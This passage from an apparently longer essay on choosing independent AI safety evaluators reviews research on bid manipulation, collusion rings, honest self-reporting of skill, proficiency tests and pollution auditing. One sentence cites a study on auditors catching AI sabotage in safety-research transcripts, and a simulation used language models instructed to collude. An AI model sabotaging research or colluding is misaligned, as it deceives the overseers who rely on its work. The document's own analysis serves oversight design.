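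In the simulation, a fifth of the honest reviewers expressed no preferences, half bid on a few papers close to their own work, and the rest bid on more. One malicious reviewer gave the highest bid to a target paper and the lowest to every other paper. The researchers ranked reviewers by how well their past work matched the target. They then gave the malicious role to reviewers at different ranks and averaged the results over 50 target papers.

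Under the usual rule, malicious bidding raised the chance that a paper's eighth-best-matched reviewer would get it from zero to 100%. It gave even the hundredth-best match a better than one in four chance. Capping assignment probabilities limited malicious bidders to a chance of at most 0.5. The cap slightly helped some who were very poor matches, because it spreads each paper across more reviewers, but their chances stayed below 0.5. The researchers also expect organisers to notice when someone from another field bids eagerly for a paper.

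The cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total match score. In the three-audit example, it keeps only 85% because there are fewer good substitutes.

A conference also has more protection if the random assignment selects a dishonest reviewer, because two honest reviewers can outvote them. Many AI audits have only one evaluator, so even a 50% chance that the evaluator is a shareholder is alarming. A committee that relied on a cap would therefore have good reason to assign at least two evaluators to important audits.

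The assignment method would also need to keep two allies off the same audit. Jecmen and colleagues extend their method to do this for reviewers who can be sorted into separate groups, such as by university, so that no two members of a group review the same paper. When they put the ICLR reviewers into random groups of 15, this extra rule made the match between reviewers and papers no worse than the cap alone did. Setting a separate limit for every pair of reviewers on every paper makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in all cases. The overlapping ties between AI evaluators may call for this harder version, but with only a dozen organisations a computer could probably still solve it.

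Jecmen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure how much a cap reduces cheating at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers are cheating. The cap also does nothing to control what evaluators write once they have the work.

### Making a single bid count for less

The cap applies equally to honest and false reports. In *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) instead try to reduce the influence of bids that look unusual for the reviewer. They built a synthetic conference with 2,446 papers and 2,483 reviewers and attacked the scoring formula that NeurIPS used in 2014. Reviewers who ranked between 16th and 31st for a paper raised their chance of getting it from zero to over 70% by bidding eagerly for it alone. The worst-matched reviewers, ranked below 2,000, had a 40% chance with the same strategy.

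One remedy is to train a statistical model on everyone's bids. The model predicts how much a reviewer with given publications and subject areas would want a given paper, and the assignment rule uses this prediction in place of the bid. If most people who publish on network security want papers on cyber attacks, a network security specialist gets a high score for such a paper whether or not she bids for it, while a biologist gets a low score even if he bids eagerly. A reviewer who tries to get a paper by bidding for it alone hurts his chances, because he withholds evidence that he suits similar papers.

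Colluding reviewers who know how the model works and can see everyone else's bids can still distort it. The 51st-ranked reviewer's chance of success rose from 5% alone to 22% with nine accomplices.

Wu and colleagues therefore add a check. Before the system accepts a reviewer as a candidate for a paper, it recalculates her score without her own bids and the bids of the few other reviewers who raise it most. If she falls out of the top 50, the system removes her as a candidate. The organisers have to decide how large a group to guard against. When the system guarded against groups of five, it caught nearly all otherwise successful attacks by groups of up to five. When it guarded against groups of four, it caught only about 40% of the attacks by groups of five that would otherwise have succeeded.

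It also removed many honest reviewers:

| Group size guarded against | Honest reviewers removed, among each paper's top 50 | Honest reviewers removed, among each paper's top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 52.8% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 13.9% |

These false alarms hardly affected the quality of the assignment, because most of the reviewers removed were unlikely to get the paper anyway and the conference had plenty of others. At the strictest setting, 24 papers had too few reviewers left, and the organisers would have had to assign reviewers to those by hand.

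An allocation committee for AI audits could not easily copy this system. It would have only a few dozen bids to learn from, while the synthetic conference had thousands of reviewers. Losing one in seven of the best candidates could also leave an audit with nobody suitable. Wu and colleagues assume that dishonest reviewers cannot alter their publications or subject areas, but AI evaluators write much of their own profile. The committee could still give more weight to what an evaluator's past work predicts than to how eagerly it asks for a particular audit.

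### What conferences have tried

Organisers could prevent bid manipulation by ignoring bids, but bids reveal interests and skills that a reviewer's publications don't show. *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from AAAI 2021, where 77.4% of assignments went to reviewers who had bid for the paper. The organisers estimated that about four-fifths of those matches might not have happened without the bids.

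The paper compares seven ways to keep bids while limiting abuse:

| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of bids | Each reviewer must bid for several papers and may get one of the others | A cheat can add bids for papers they are very unlikely to get |
| Random display | Each reviewer sees, and bids on, a random selection of papers | A cap with the same protection gives matches at least as good |
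| No reciprocal pairs | If Alice reviews Bob's paper, Bob cannot review hers | Misses lone cheats, longer chains and favours repaid elsewhere |
| Geographic diversity | A paper's reviewers must come from different regions | Misses lone cheats and groups spread over several regions |
| Predicted bids | A model trained on all bids replaces each reviewer's own | Serves people with unusual interests badly |
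| Reviewer clusters | Each paper goes to a cluster of m similar reviewers, then to members drawn at random | Needs clusters of equal size and similar expertise |
| Capped random assignment | No pairing has a probability above q | The best way to cheat is obvious: bid only for the target |

Some of these defences lower the total match score only slightly at a large conference. At AAAI 2021, banning reciprocal pairs reduced it by 0.01%, and requiring geographic diversity reduced it by 0.85%. AAAI 2022 combined geographic diversity with a minimum number of bids and used capped random assignment for part of its papers.

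Predicting bids may also weaken reviewers' incentive to bid. When Jecmen and colleagues deleted the bids of 1,000 reviewers from the synthetic conference, one reviewer at a time, most of them were assigned exactly the same papers. An honest reviewer who noticed this might stop bidding, which would leave the model with less data to learn from.

Reviewer clusters may suit AI audits better than they suit conferences. If three organisations have shown that they can audit cyber risks, a committee can draw one of them by lot. Each has a one in three chance, however much it says it wants the job, and the public can understand the procedure without knowing about linear programming. The committee must know that all three are competent, though, and for a new kind of audit it may not be able to find three competent organisations.

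### A classroom of deliberate cheats

Most of these tests use cheats that the researchers programmed. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (Jecmen, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) uses real people. The researchers asked students on a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University, most of them PhD students in computer science, to act as reviewers for an imaginary conference with 28 invented papers. Each student received a profile with three subject areas and one paper they had supposedly written. Most belonged to a group of two to four, whose members tried to get assigned to each other's papers in the second round. The few without a group each had a target paper.

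In the first round, which 35 students completed, they bid honestly. Then 31 bid as cheats, after being warned that the organisers were looking for suspicious patterns and could change the assignment if they found any.

The researchers added random honest bidders to each group of cheats and ran the standard assignment rule 100 times per group. They counted a cheat as successful if he was assigned at least one target paper. The simplest form of cheating worked at least as well as the more complex ones. Eleven students bid for their friends' papers and stayed mostly neutral on others in their field, while nine bid for their friends' papers and against most others in their field. Both approaches succeeded every time. Four students arranged a circle in which each member bid for one other member's paper, and they usually succeeded. Two tried to guess which other papers would be unpopular, with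 mixed results. Three also coordinated all their other bids, and mostly failed.

Three simple detectors then ranked the bidders by how suspicious their bids were. The first subtracted each person's positive bids from their negative ones, and on average it placed cheats about a quarter of the way down the list. The second flagged pairs who had bid for each other's papers, and the third flagged bids that did not fit the overall pattern, but neither did better than chance. Some students had stayed neutral on a friend's paper to avoid looking too connected, and with only 28 papers, many honest pairs bid for each other's papers by coincidence.

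When the researchers used the students' behaviour to simulate a conference with 5,000 reviewers, the detector for colluding pairs became very effective, because honest pairs rarely bid for each other's papers by chance among so many reviewers. It still missed colluding groups of three or four. The field of AI evaluation is much closer in size to the classroom than to the simulated conference, so such coincidences would be common there too.

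The students had nothing to gain or lose, and Jecmen and colleagues warn that real cheats may behave differently. Real cheats can also read the research and adapt.

### Groups that trade favours

Cheating of this kind does happen at conferences, and the most recent case concerns AAAI-27. According to *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), AAAI reported in July 2026 that it had evidence suggesting reviewers had coordinated outside the bidding system to get each other's papers. AAAI blocked reciprocal pairs, set up an audit of the remaining cases, and warned that confirmed offenders could have their papers rejected without review or be banned for several years.

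In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman described rings whose members hid their conflicts of interest and bid for one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. In 2020, T. N. Vijaykumar wrote about possible fraud at computer architecture conferences. His article quotes a statement that investigators elsewhere in the Association for Computing Machinery had found committee members and authors colluding to "bid and push for each other's papers". In older and more extreme cases, authors invented reviewers. Public accounts give few details, so it is hard to tell how common such schemes are. None of these cases involves AI safety evaluators.

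Organisations that evaluate AI could trade favours whenever they judge one another, not only when they apply for licences. If a committee asks two evaluators to check each other's findings, they could agree not to look too closely. A ban on reciprocal pairs would stop that arrangement but not one in which P checks R's work this year and R checks P's work next year.

Zhou and colleagues simulated how such favours affect a conference from start to finish. Language models played 140 reviewers with profiles taken from real researchers, and 92 of these reviewers had also written some of the 100 artificial papers. The researchers ran the conference once with everyone honest, then in two versions where some authors colluded in rings of two or three. About 18 authors colluded in one of these versions and about 47 in the other. Ring members targeted only papers that matched their real expertise, which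 makes the scheme harder to spot than in simulations where cheats bid outside their field.

The rings got far more of the assignments they wanted:

| Outcome | Everyone honest | With collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted pairings that occurred | 18–23% | 62–64% |
| Target papers with at least one ring member as reviewer | 28–30% | 72–77% |

Ring members then scored those papers about two points higher, on a scale of one to ten, than their honest reviewers did. Each paper had three reviewers, so its average score rose by just under 0.9 points compared with the honest conference. With 47 colluders, the average score across the whole conference rose only from 4.34 to 4.72, and the list of the 30 best papers hardly changed.

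The size of these effects depends on the simulation's design. In the assignment formula, the highest bid added four points to a pairing's score, while a perfect match of expertise added at most one. A committee that gave more weight to expertise would reduce collusion rings' influence over assignments. The colluders were language models instructed to collude, so the simulation cannot measure how often people would collude.

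Zhou and colleagues also tested several detectors on the bids, which either accused many innocent people or missed most of the colluders. In the conference with 18 colluders, a detector that searches for dense clusters of reviewers bidding for each other's papers flagged 16 of the colluders and 73 innocent reviewers. Another detector, which looked only at the strongest bids, flagged about four people on average, of whom about three were colluders. With 47 colluders, it flagged about seven people, of whom six were colluders.

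### Looking at what a group changes

Bids show which papers reviewers wanted to review. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much a suspected group's reviews helped its own papers get accepted. The method borrows from the VCG auction, which sets a bidder's payment by comparing the outcome with and without that bidder. Suppose 20 reviewers are under suspicion and the conference accepted 12 of their papers. If it would have accepted only seven without the group's reviews, those reviews accounted for five acceptances.

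An honest group might also have such an effect by luck, so the method repeats the comparison for 200 random groups of the same size, removing each group's reviews in turn. It raises an alarm only if at most one of the random groups had as large an effect. Two further tests check whether the suspects lowered the scores of everyone else's papers, and whether their own papers received unusually inconsistent scores, as they would if allies praised them and other reviewers did not.

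The researchers tried this on the scores from ICLR 2021, which had 2,594 submissions and 10,022 reviews. The reviewers' identities were secret, so the researchers assigned reviewers to papers at random, invented a ring whose members were two and a half times as likely as others to review each other's papers, and altered the ring's scores. They tried rings of 2 to 150 members and several strategies, from blatant favouritism to small nudges. The three tests together caught nearly every ring of about 20 or more, while a single test generally needed a ring of about 50.

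Each test wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest groups. That limit applies to each test separately, so an organiser who acted on a flag from any one of them could wrongly accuse up to 3% of honest groups.

Organisers usually do not know which group to suspect, so a second method searches for the most suspicious one. It sorts reviewers into clusters with similar research interests and institutions, then adds and removes members. It produces a broad list and a strict one. The broad list contained about 80% of the colluders, but only about 55% of the people on it were guilty. For larger rings, the strict list contained only about a fifth of the colluders, but over 90% of the people on it were guilty. The method also corrects for searching many possible groups, which makes small rings harder to prove. The broad list reliably passed the corrected test once a ring had about 30 members, and the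 strict list once it had about 120.

A method that needs 20 colluders and thousands of scores could not detect two of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members trading favours, and it stops working once the colluders outnumber everyone else. A licensing agency could still apply the same idea by recalculating a result without P's judgements. If R would then have lost its licence, the agency would know that P's opinion was decisive and could ask a third party to check it.

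### Why honest specialists look like colluders

Two people who work on the same narrow problem have legitimate reasons to want to review each other's papers, and they often admire each other's work because they agree on what good work looks like. In the conference that Zhou and colleagues simulated, even when no one colluded, reviewers gave the highest possible bid to 16–18% of the papers that they would have targeted as colluders. The detector that looked for dense clusters flagged so many innocent people because it was partly detecting groups of people in the same research field.

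The low rate of false alarms that Rabinovitz and colleagues report does not settle this problem. They compare a suspected group with random groups, but a group of honest specialists is not random. For their test on data without collusion, they did not know who had written which review, so they linked reviews to reviewers at random. This would have removed any tendency of real specialists to favour each other's approach, so the test could not measure how often the method wrongly flags them.

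In AI evaluation, the overlap would be even greater. Suppose again that only two organisations know how to audit the monitoring of internal agents. Both will bid for audit Z, each is the best judge of the other's plan, and they may well have hired each other's former staff. If each ranks the other first, the rankings could reflect either collusion or accurate judgement.

Even a test with a low false-positive rate can raise false alarms if an agency applies it to every pair of evaluators. Twelve organisations form 66 pairs. If the test wrongly flags 1% of honest pairs and the results are independent, the agency has a 48% chance of flagging at least one pair even if none have colluded. Publishing that result could ruin two honest evaluators, and a developer that disliked their reports would have a reason to cite it.

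A flag can therefore justify an inquiry but not a penalty. Investigators would need evidence that shared expertise cannot explain, such as messages arranging the exchange, an undeclared payment, or a favorable judgement that the evaluator cannot support from its own records. They could also give the same material to an evaluator with no tie to either party and see whether it agrees. AAAI likewise threatens bans only for violations it has confirmed.

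In the meantime, an agency can stop the two organisations from judging each other without accusing either, provided a third organisation understands the subject.

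## Testing claimed expertise instead of trusting it

An agency looking for a third organisation with expertise in a subject must first find out which organisations have it. The easiest way is to ask the candidates, and researchers in several fields have measured how well such answers indicate actual expertise.

### How well people know their own skill

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills to 0.63 for language skills, with 0.22 for medical skills. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig, 2024) found a correlation of 0.30 between self-rated and measured intelligence across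 36,833 people.

With a correlation of 0.29 between self-ratings and skill, picking the candidate with the higher self-rating is a little better than guessing. If both measures follow bell curves, that candidate is the more skilled of two about 59% of the time. Candidates for a contract have more reason to exaggerate than most research participants, so their self-ratings may predict skill less well.

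Self-ratings were more accurate when they concerned a specific skill, and when the task was simple, familiar and easy to score objectively. Auditing the monitoring of AI agents is complicated and new, and scoring it usually requires judgment. An assigner will probably learn more by asking whether a candidate has attacked a similar monitoring system than by asking candidates to rate their own expertise in AI safety.

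In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The specialists rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about their subject, then answered between five and ten such questions. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.85, even at workshops where most participants had only heard each other speak for about a minute. But colleagues' ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. None of the twelve correlations between the two, calculated for each workshop before and after a group discussion, was statistically significant.

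The study did not compare self-ratings with accuracy, but they were so similar to peer ratings that the result would probably have been much the same. The groups were also small. With 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, and nine of the twelve correlations suggested that more respected experts were somewhat more accurate. Reputation may therefore be somewhat useful, but references from colleagues will mostly repeat what the candidate already claims. In most of the workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was at least about as accurate as its most respected member's. An assigner who cannot identify the best evaluator might do better to hire two and have them compare findings.

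Studies of reviewers are similarly discouraging. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, asked 306 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal about their training and careers, then compared the answers with editors' ratings of all 2,856 of their reviews over four years. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded research project did not predict better reviews. A statistical model using all the answers scored 0.52 at separating acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, background might matter more in an unscreened pool, because the journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly did badly, and editors rated only about 7% of the reviews unsatisfactory.

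Astronomers who apply for time on ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, review one another's proposals and state how well they know each subject. In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026), 228 of them gave 3,420 ratings of other people's reviews, seeing only the text of each review. Reviews by people who had claimed little or no knowledge of the topic scored about as well as reviews by those who had called it their own field. But the raters judged how clear, specific and constructive the comments were, so a highly rated comment could still be wrong.

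A person's self-reports can also contradict each other. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) describes 1,370 assignments in which a proposal matched expertise keywords the reviewer had listed, yet the reviewer claimed little or no expertise after seeing the proposal.

*Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) found that confident reviewers at AI conferences wrote more about a paper's soundness, while less confident ones wrote more about its clarity. This suggests that self-ratings reflect something about how people work, but it doesn't show that the confident reviewers were right.

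In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that people with varying levels of experience in AI safety mostly did badly at auditing AI research.

Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally outperform lay people within their own field, so a biologist would probably still audit biological risks better than a novice. A CV can help an assigner exclude plainly unqualified candidates, but it is a weak basis for choosing among the rest.

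### Testing only some of the claimants

Testing every candidate well would be expensive for an assigner. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how few people it can test while leaving nobody with a reason to exaggerate. In their example, students report their own scores on a home exam, and the teacher can call some of them in to repeat it under supervision.

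Each student has a true score between 0 and 1 and wants the highest possible grade. The teacher chooses a cutoff g and a largest penalty p, so the worst possible grade is −p. A student who claims a score of t then faces this rule:

- If t is no higher than g, the student gets g without a test.
- If t is above g, the teacher tests the student with probability (t − g)/(t + p).
- If there is no test, or the test confirms the claim, the student gets t.
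- If the test contradicts the claim, the student gets −p.

Suppose a student falsely claims a score t above the cutoff, and let q be the probability of a test. She gets t with probability 1 − q and −p with probability q, so her expected grade is

(1 − q)t − qp = t − q(t + p) = t − (t − g) = g.

A bigger lie earns a higher grade if it succeeds but is more likely to be tested. These two effects cancel exactly, so every false claim earns g on average. An honest student gets the higher of g and her true score, so she never does worse than a liar, whatever the other students report.

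With a cutoff of 0.5 and a penalty of 0, the teacher tests a claim of 0.8 with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A student whose true score is 0.6 could claim 0.8 and avoid the test 62.5% of the time, but her average grade would be 0.5, lower than the 0.6 she would get by being honest.

The drawback is that weak students get higher grades than they deserve, since everyone below 0.5 gets 0.5. If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the teacher tests about 15% of students and the average upward error is 0.125. Other cutoffs and penalties give different results for the same spread of scores:

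| Cutoff g | Average upward error | Share tested if p = 0 | Share tested if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 3% | 2% |

A penalty of 1 could be a deposit equal to the reward for a perfect grade. Evaluators would lose the deposit if a test exposed a false claim.

Meir and colleagues prove that these cutoff rules are the best among all rules under which honesty is always a best choice, honest people never get less than their true score, and no grade falls below −p. For any such rule, some cutoff rule tests no more people on average and has no larger an upward error, either on average or in the worst case. This holds for any distribution of skill, as long as tests reveal skill exactly.

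The proof sets the cutoff g to the most that a liar can expect under the rival rule. Honest people must get at least g under the rival rule, or they would lie, so the rival rule gives weak candidates at least as much as the cutoff rule does. To stop any lie from being worth more than g, the rival rule must also test each claim at least as often as the cutoff rule does.

The rule keeps people honest even if the assigner doesn't know how skill is distributed, but not knowing makes it harder to choose a good cutoff. In one variant, the assigner sets each person's cutoff using everyone else's reports. With n people, this can raise the average error by as much as 1/n, which is trivial for thousands of students but about 0.08 for twelve evaluators.

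In AI audits, the grade could represent a rate of pay or priority for work. It should not decide on its own who audits a dangerous system, because an evaluator with a true score of 0.1 would get a grade of 0.5 without taking a test. The rule also assumes people know their own skill. An evaluator who sincerely claims 0.8 but tests at 0.7 gets the same zero as a fraud, which is harsh given how poorly people judge their own skill.

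Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider an assigner who pays for each check or has a fixed budget, and who may tolerate some lies. In their model, candidates above a certain level of competence tell the truth. Everyone below it exaggerates, because an honest report would bring them little, and they choose the claim with the highest expected payoff, given the risk of a check. An assigner that can run only a few tests should therefore expect most false claims to come from the least competent candidates.

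### When the test itself is unreliable

The cutoff rule would punish a good evaluator for an honest claim if she had a bad day or faced an unfamiliar kind of flaw. Meir and colleagues address this with a proper scoring rule, a formula that compares a claim with a later result. Under this rule, evaluators earn the highest average reward by claiming exactly the result they expect to get on average.

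Suppose an evaluator claims t and her test result is s. One such formula gives her 2st − t². If her results average v, her expected reward is

2vt − t² = v² − (t − v)².

The last term is zero if she claims v and lowers her reward if she claims anything else. If her true skill is 0.6, she receives 0.36 on average for claiming 0.6 and 0.32 for claiming 0.8. Small honest mistakes lower her average reward only slightly, by 0.0025 for a claim of 0.65.

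If the assigner applied this formula only to the people it tests and believed everyone else, evaluators who escaped a test would still gain by exaggerating. Meir and colleagues therefore choose the chance of a test and the possible grades so that the overall average follows the formula. In their simplest version, the assigner tests a claim of t with probability t. An untested evaluator's grade is t + 1/4, while a tested evaluator's is 2s − 3/4, whatever she claimed. Her average grade is then 1/4 + 2vt − t², so she still does best by claiming v.

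When tests are unreliable, more claimants must be tested to keep claims honest. If skill is spread evenly, this rule tests half of all claimants and has an average upward error of about 0.083. With exact tests and the same maximum penalty, the cutoff rule could achieve the same error by testing about 11% of claimants.

The scoring rule also protects honest evaluators only on average. An evaluator with a true skill of 0.6 who scores 0.3 on the test gets a grade of −0.15, so she would owe money if the grade were her pay. A more elaborate version reduces the error but needs larger penalties or more tests. Meir and colleagues have not shown that either version is the best possible.

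### When the evaluator wants one particular audit

These rules assume that people care only about their grade. In the three-audit example, evaluator C has a true score of 0.2 for audit X and secretly holds shares in the developer. Suppose the assigner uses a cutoff of 0.5 and no penalty, and pays $200,000 times the grade. C earns $100,000 by reporting honestly. If C claims 0.8 instead, C earns $160,000 with probability 0.625 and nothing otherwise, which also averages $100,000.

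Now suppose that a grade of 0.8 would get C the audit but a grade of 0.5 would not. C would write a favorable verdict, which it expects to raise the value of its shares by $500,000. Lying is now worth 0.625 × $660,000 = $412,500 on average, more than four times as much as telling the truth. To remove this advantage, the assigner would have to fine C about $833,000 whenever a test exposed the lie, or test claims of 0.8 about 85% of the time. The assigner cannot calculate either figure without knowing about the shares.

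Competition for the work causes a similar problem even if nobody owns shares. Meir and colleagues say that their rule can be used to allocate something only if each person's chances depend on their own report alone. For audit Y, B honestly claims a score of 0.8. C's true score is 0.7, so C loses if it is honest too. If C claims 0.9 instead, the cutoff rule tests it with probability 0.44, so C avoids a test and wins the audit 56% of the time.

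The assigner can prevent this by always testing the winner before confirming the award. This requires at least one test per audit and stops C from getting either X or Y with a false claim. But if A held the shares instead of C, A would easily pass the test for X, so the assigner would still need to check for financial interests.

Tests are also bad at detecting evaluators who hide their skill. The cutoff rule never tests low claims, and anyone can fail a test on purpose. If B hides its skill to avoid audit Y, only its past work is likely to reveal that skill.

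### Proficiency tests and hidden cases

A proficiency test for audit Z could use a copy of a developer's monitoring system in which the tester has planted flaws, such as a setting that hides an agent's traffic. Candidates would have a fixed time to find them.

*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* suggests giving such tests to novices as well as experts. If novices do just as well, either the test does not measure the skill or the experts do not have it. A test that is too easy or too hard hides real differences, because everyone scores well or everyone scores badly. For AI audits, the novices might be competent software engineers who have never examined a monitoring system.

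The test also has to be long enough to distinguish strong evaluators from weak ones. Suppose a strong evaluator has an 80% chance of finding each flaw and a weak one has a 50% chance, independently of the others. With ten flaws and a pass mark of seven, the strong evaluator fails 12% of the time and the weak one passes 17% of the time. With 40 flaws and a pass mark of 27, both errors fall to about 2%. But most people who could devise those 40 flaws are evaluators or developers' staff, who may know the candidates or want to take the test themselves.

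Tests of AI auditing also go out of date quickly. Candidates talk to each other, so they soon know about a planted flaw in advance. Developers change their systems, and someone who could find weaknesses in last year's monitoring may struggle with this year's. If candidates use AI tools, a pass may depend as much on the tool as on the person, and a better tool can make an old test trivial.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that an audit's findings should apply only to the version examined, so a new version needs a fresh assessment. By the same reasoning, an evaluator's test result should have an expiry date and state which tools the evaluator used. Every renewal requires new cases, so testing is a continuing expense.

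People may also work harder on a test than on an ordinary audit. To measure how well they usually work, the assigner could arrange for a developer to hide a known flaw in the material for a real audit. An evaluator that skipped the dull parts of the logs would probably miss it. The flaw should go into a copy of the system or its records, because a deliberate weakness in a live system could endanger users.

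The developer would have to help plant the flaw and could reveal it to an evaluator it liked. The planted flaw would also take up time the evaluator could have spent looking for real ones. Because a single audit has room for only a few planted flaws, building up a reliable score could take years.

### Certificates and past work

A certificate lets many assigners rely on the same test. It should cover one field, such as biological misuse or agent monitoring, because an expert in one field may know little about another. It should also name the people who passed, since an organisation can lose its only specialist. But narrow certificates cost more to run, and a strict standard could leave a field with only one or two qualified evaluators.

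Course certificates are less convincing evidence of expertise. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* describes earlier attempts to train journal reviewers. Workshops at one journal were popular but did not improve reviews. Another journal's self-teaching package helped reviewers find more errors, but the gain was small and disappeared within six months.

Regulators do not yet have a good standard to certify against. Organisations that want IVO status in California must obtain it by 2028, but Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the American laws and bills borrow from existing guidance because AI evaluation has no standards of its own.

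Scoring evaluators on their past work takes less effort than testing them. Conferences already use software that compares reviewers' publications with submitted papers. *RATE* (2026) presents a system of this kind and tests it on 1,055 expertise ratings that reviewers gave themselves after reading each paper's title and abstract. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (2023) also uses self-ratings, though from scientists who had read the papers, and finds that existing algorithms make many errors. In *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020), the software's scores flatly contradicted reviewers' self-reports in only about 10% of cases. These comparisons measure how well software predicts self-ratings, so they cannot show whether the self-ratings are accurate.

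A good record in one kind of work may not carry over to another. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) examines reviewers at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference. Reviewers with middling records as authors came closer to the community's average verdict on papers than those with the best or worst records. The average verdict can be wrong, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that the most successful AI researchers would make the best auditors.

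Some records may be more useful than others. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* asked 76 people questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their employer, title and age did not clearly affect their performance, but those who had published at least one paper or technical report were better at judging how certain to be. For an AI evaluator, the most relevant record is its earlier audits, but new evaluators have none, and confidentiality may hide the most informative parts of an experienced evaluator's reports.

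### Inspecting finished audits

Callaham and Tercier concluded that because reviewers' backgrounds predict so little, all but the smallest journals should routinely rate the reviews they receive. An assigner could similarly ask an independent specialist to inspect finished audits, repeat some of the tests and look for flaws the first team missed. A thorough inspection could cost nearly as much as a second audit. Reading only the report is cheaper, but as with the ALMA ratings, the inspector may end up judging how well the evaluator writes.

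The developer should not provide the ratings. When ALMA asked astronomers to rate the reviews of their own proposals, they tended to give higher ratings when the reviewer had ranked the proposal well. ALMA later had other reviewers rate the reviews without seeing the rankings. If developers' ratings determined who conducted future audits, evaluators would again have a reason to be lenient, even if an independent committee made the final choice.

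Inspectors don't need to examine every job. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) models a planner who repeatedly gives a resource to one of several people, each of whom can exaggerate how much it is worth to them. The planner can inspect the winner afterwards but cannot take the resource back or impose a fine, so the only available penalty for lying is a lower chance of winning in later rounds.

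Under their rule, the number of inspections grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds adds only a fixed number of inspections. The total loss from giving the resource to the wrong person stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of rounds.

The guarantee is less helpful for a short series of audits. The limit on inspections grows with the cube of the number of participants, so it is 64 times as high for twelve evaluators as for three. The threat of losing future work also means little to an evaluator who is about to leave the field or join the developer.

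Inspection can also come too late. If an inspector finds a flaw the evaluator missed six months after the audit, the developer may already have released the model. For the most dangerous systems, the assigner should therefore test the evaluator before the audit and have someone inspect the work before release.

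## Do disclosure and independent selection change what auditors report?

A skilled evaluator may still report what the developer wants to hear. Disclosure and independent selection are meant to prevent this, but most of the evidence on whether they work comes from outside AI. Economists have studied independent selection among pollution auditors in India and municipal auditors in Italy. Psychologists have studied disclosure, often in experiments where students estimate how much money is in a jar.

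### A trial with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant and allowed the regulator to strike off firms for false reports.

Prices suggested that the system was failing anyway. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (then roughly $800), but plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plant representatives told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, too little to pay for the required laboratory tests.

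Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
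- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers made surprise visits to a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

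Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found 59% of plants above it. The auditors also placed 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that held only 19% of the engineers' readings. Many auditors had apparently made up passing numbers that would look real.

| Measure | Plant hires and pays | Reformed system |
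|---|---|---|
| How much more often auditors than engineers found a pollutant within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors' average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Readings still clustered just below the limit, which shows that some false reporting continued.

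Plants in the reformed system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This result is less secure than the one on reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings shrank the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

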